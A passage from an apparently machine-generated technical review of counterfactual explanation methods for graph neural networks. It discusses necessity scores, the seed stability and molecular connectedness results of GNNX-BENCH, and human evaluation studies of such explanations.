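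For example, suppose a counterfactual has three edits, of which the first flips the label by itself and the other two do nothing. Of the six smaller non-empty subsets, the three without the first edit fail to flip the label, so the score is 0.5. Adding more useless edits leaves it at 0.5. If two edits are both needed and eight others do nothing, about three quarters of the smaller subsets fail to flip the label, and the score is 0.75. A counterfactual can therefore score fairly high even if many of its edits are redundant.

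On BA-2Motifs, RSGG-CE scored 0.73 with an average of 8.5 edits, about what it would score if flipping the label took two particular edits and the rest had no effect. GIST scored 0.46, D4Explainer 0.40 and CF² 0.38. A score below 0.5 means that many different subsets of the edits can flip the label by themselves. Scores were higher on real data. On Graph-SST5, for instance, CF² scored 0.96, D4Explainer 0.94 and RSGG-CE 0.91. For the largest explanations, Villia and colleagues must have sampled the subsets, because 30 edits have more than a billion of them.

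The node-classification scores seem to be counted differently. CF-GNNExplainer scored 0.5 on Tree-Cycles even though it deleted only one edge each time and so had no unnecessary edits, while the exhaustive search's single edits scored 1. D4Explainer's score of 0.000 on BA-Shapes is clear under either count, because it made about 35 edits per node and practically any subset of them flipped the label.

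### Random seeds and broken molecules

Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) raised some of these concerns in *GNNX-BENCH*, which they describe as the first benchmark of counterfactual explainers for graph networks. They trained RCExplainer, CF² and CLEAR with three random seeds each and compared the counterfactuals for the same graph. They measured overlap as the number of edges that two counterfactuals share, divided by the number found in at least one of them.

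| Dataset | RCExplainer | CF² | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.96–0.98 | 0.89–0.90 | Out of memory |
| MUTAG | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53–0.55 |
| IMDB-B | 0.99–1.00 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.27–0.28 |

RCExplainer and CF² have very high stability scores here, but Kosan and colleagues note that counterfactuals with few edits all resemble the original graph and therefore one another. If two seeds each delete a different bond from a molecule with 31 bonds, the two counterfactuals share 29 of the 31 bonds and score 0.94, although the explanations have nothing in common. On a molecule of this size, RCExplainer's lowest score of 0.96 would mean that two seeds usually picked different bonds.

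The measure used in Villia and colleagues' 2026 noise test avoids this problem by comparing only the edits, so the two seeds in the example would score 0. But when a method returns several counterfactuals, the measure keeps only the best match of all the pairs, which favours methods that return many. It also tests the effect of noise in the graph rather than that of the seed.

Changing the classifier's architecture had a much larger effect than changing the seed. On the AIDS dataset, RCExplainer flipped 90 per cent of the labels when the classifier was a graph attention network, but only 7 to 14 per cent with the three other architectures.

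A molecule is almost always in one piece, so Kosan and colleagues also tested feasibility by counting how many counterfactuals were connected and comparing this with the number expected from the original molecules. On Mutagenicity, 70 of RCExplainer's counterfactuals were connected, against an expected 233. None of CF²'s were, against an expected 207. The shortfall was statistically significant on AIDS too, but not on the much smaller MUTAG dataset. RCExplainer usually deleted a single bond, so in about 70 per cent of cases that bond must have been outside any ring, where deleting one bond splits the molecule.

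Kosan and colleagues suggested using generative models to keep counterfactuals realistic. GDCE-I does this, and its results on Mutagenicity support the suggestion, though the August 2026 test checked valences, not whether the graphs were connected.

In the 2023 benchmark, all the edges CF-GNNExplainer deleted on Tree-Cycles and 92 per cent of those it deleted on BA-Shapes belonged to the planted motif, far more than in the 2026 study. The two studies used different classifiers and definitions, so the drop may not be due to the method.

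### Evidence from people

No published study seems to have tested counterfactuals from the learned generators with chemists or other users. The available studies cover other kinds of explanation. "Human-guided" in the title of the RLHEX paper by Wang and colleagues refers to principles that people wrote in advance, namely that the molecules should change the prediction, be valid, and be few enough for an expert to check by hand.

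In a survey for *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity* (2021), fifteen medicinal chemists answered 24 questions, such as which atoms cause a molecule's low solubility. They chose among coloured maps of the molecule without knowing which method had made each one, and clearly preferred those from models trained with the paper's two extra constraints. However, the survey generally left out molecules when the model's prediction was badly wrong. A similar survey of counterfactuals would miss many cases where an edit fools the classifier.

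*GraphXAIN* (2024) turns explanations of graph networks into written narratives. In its evaluation, machine-learning researchers and practitioners rated three kinds of explanation on eight five-point scales, including trust, satisfaction and how convincing the explanations were. Such ratings can't show whether an explanation is faithful, because an adversarial edit that happens to look chemically sensible could score well on every scale.

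*Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021) comes closest to studying this question. Participants saw a graph, a smaller subgraph that explained the prediction, and a counterfactual taken from that subgraph, and rated the explanation. The paper conjectures that people first check quickly whether the explanation lets them reproduce the model's prediction, and consider the counterfactual only if it does. These counterfactuals were designed to be small, much smaller than those from GIST, which makes 25 or more edits to a sentence or a molecule.

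Asking people to predict the classifier's output would also be a better test than asking for their opinion. Chemists could study some counterfactuals and then guess how the classifier labels new molecules. If their guesses became more accurate, they would have learned something about the classifier from the counterfactuals, whether or not the edited molecules could exist.
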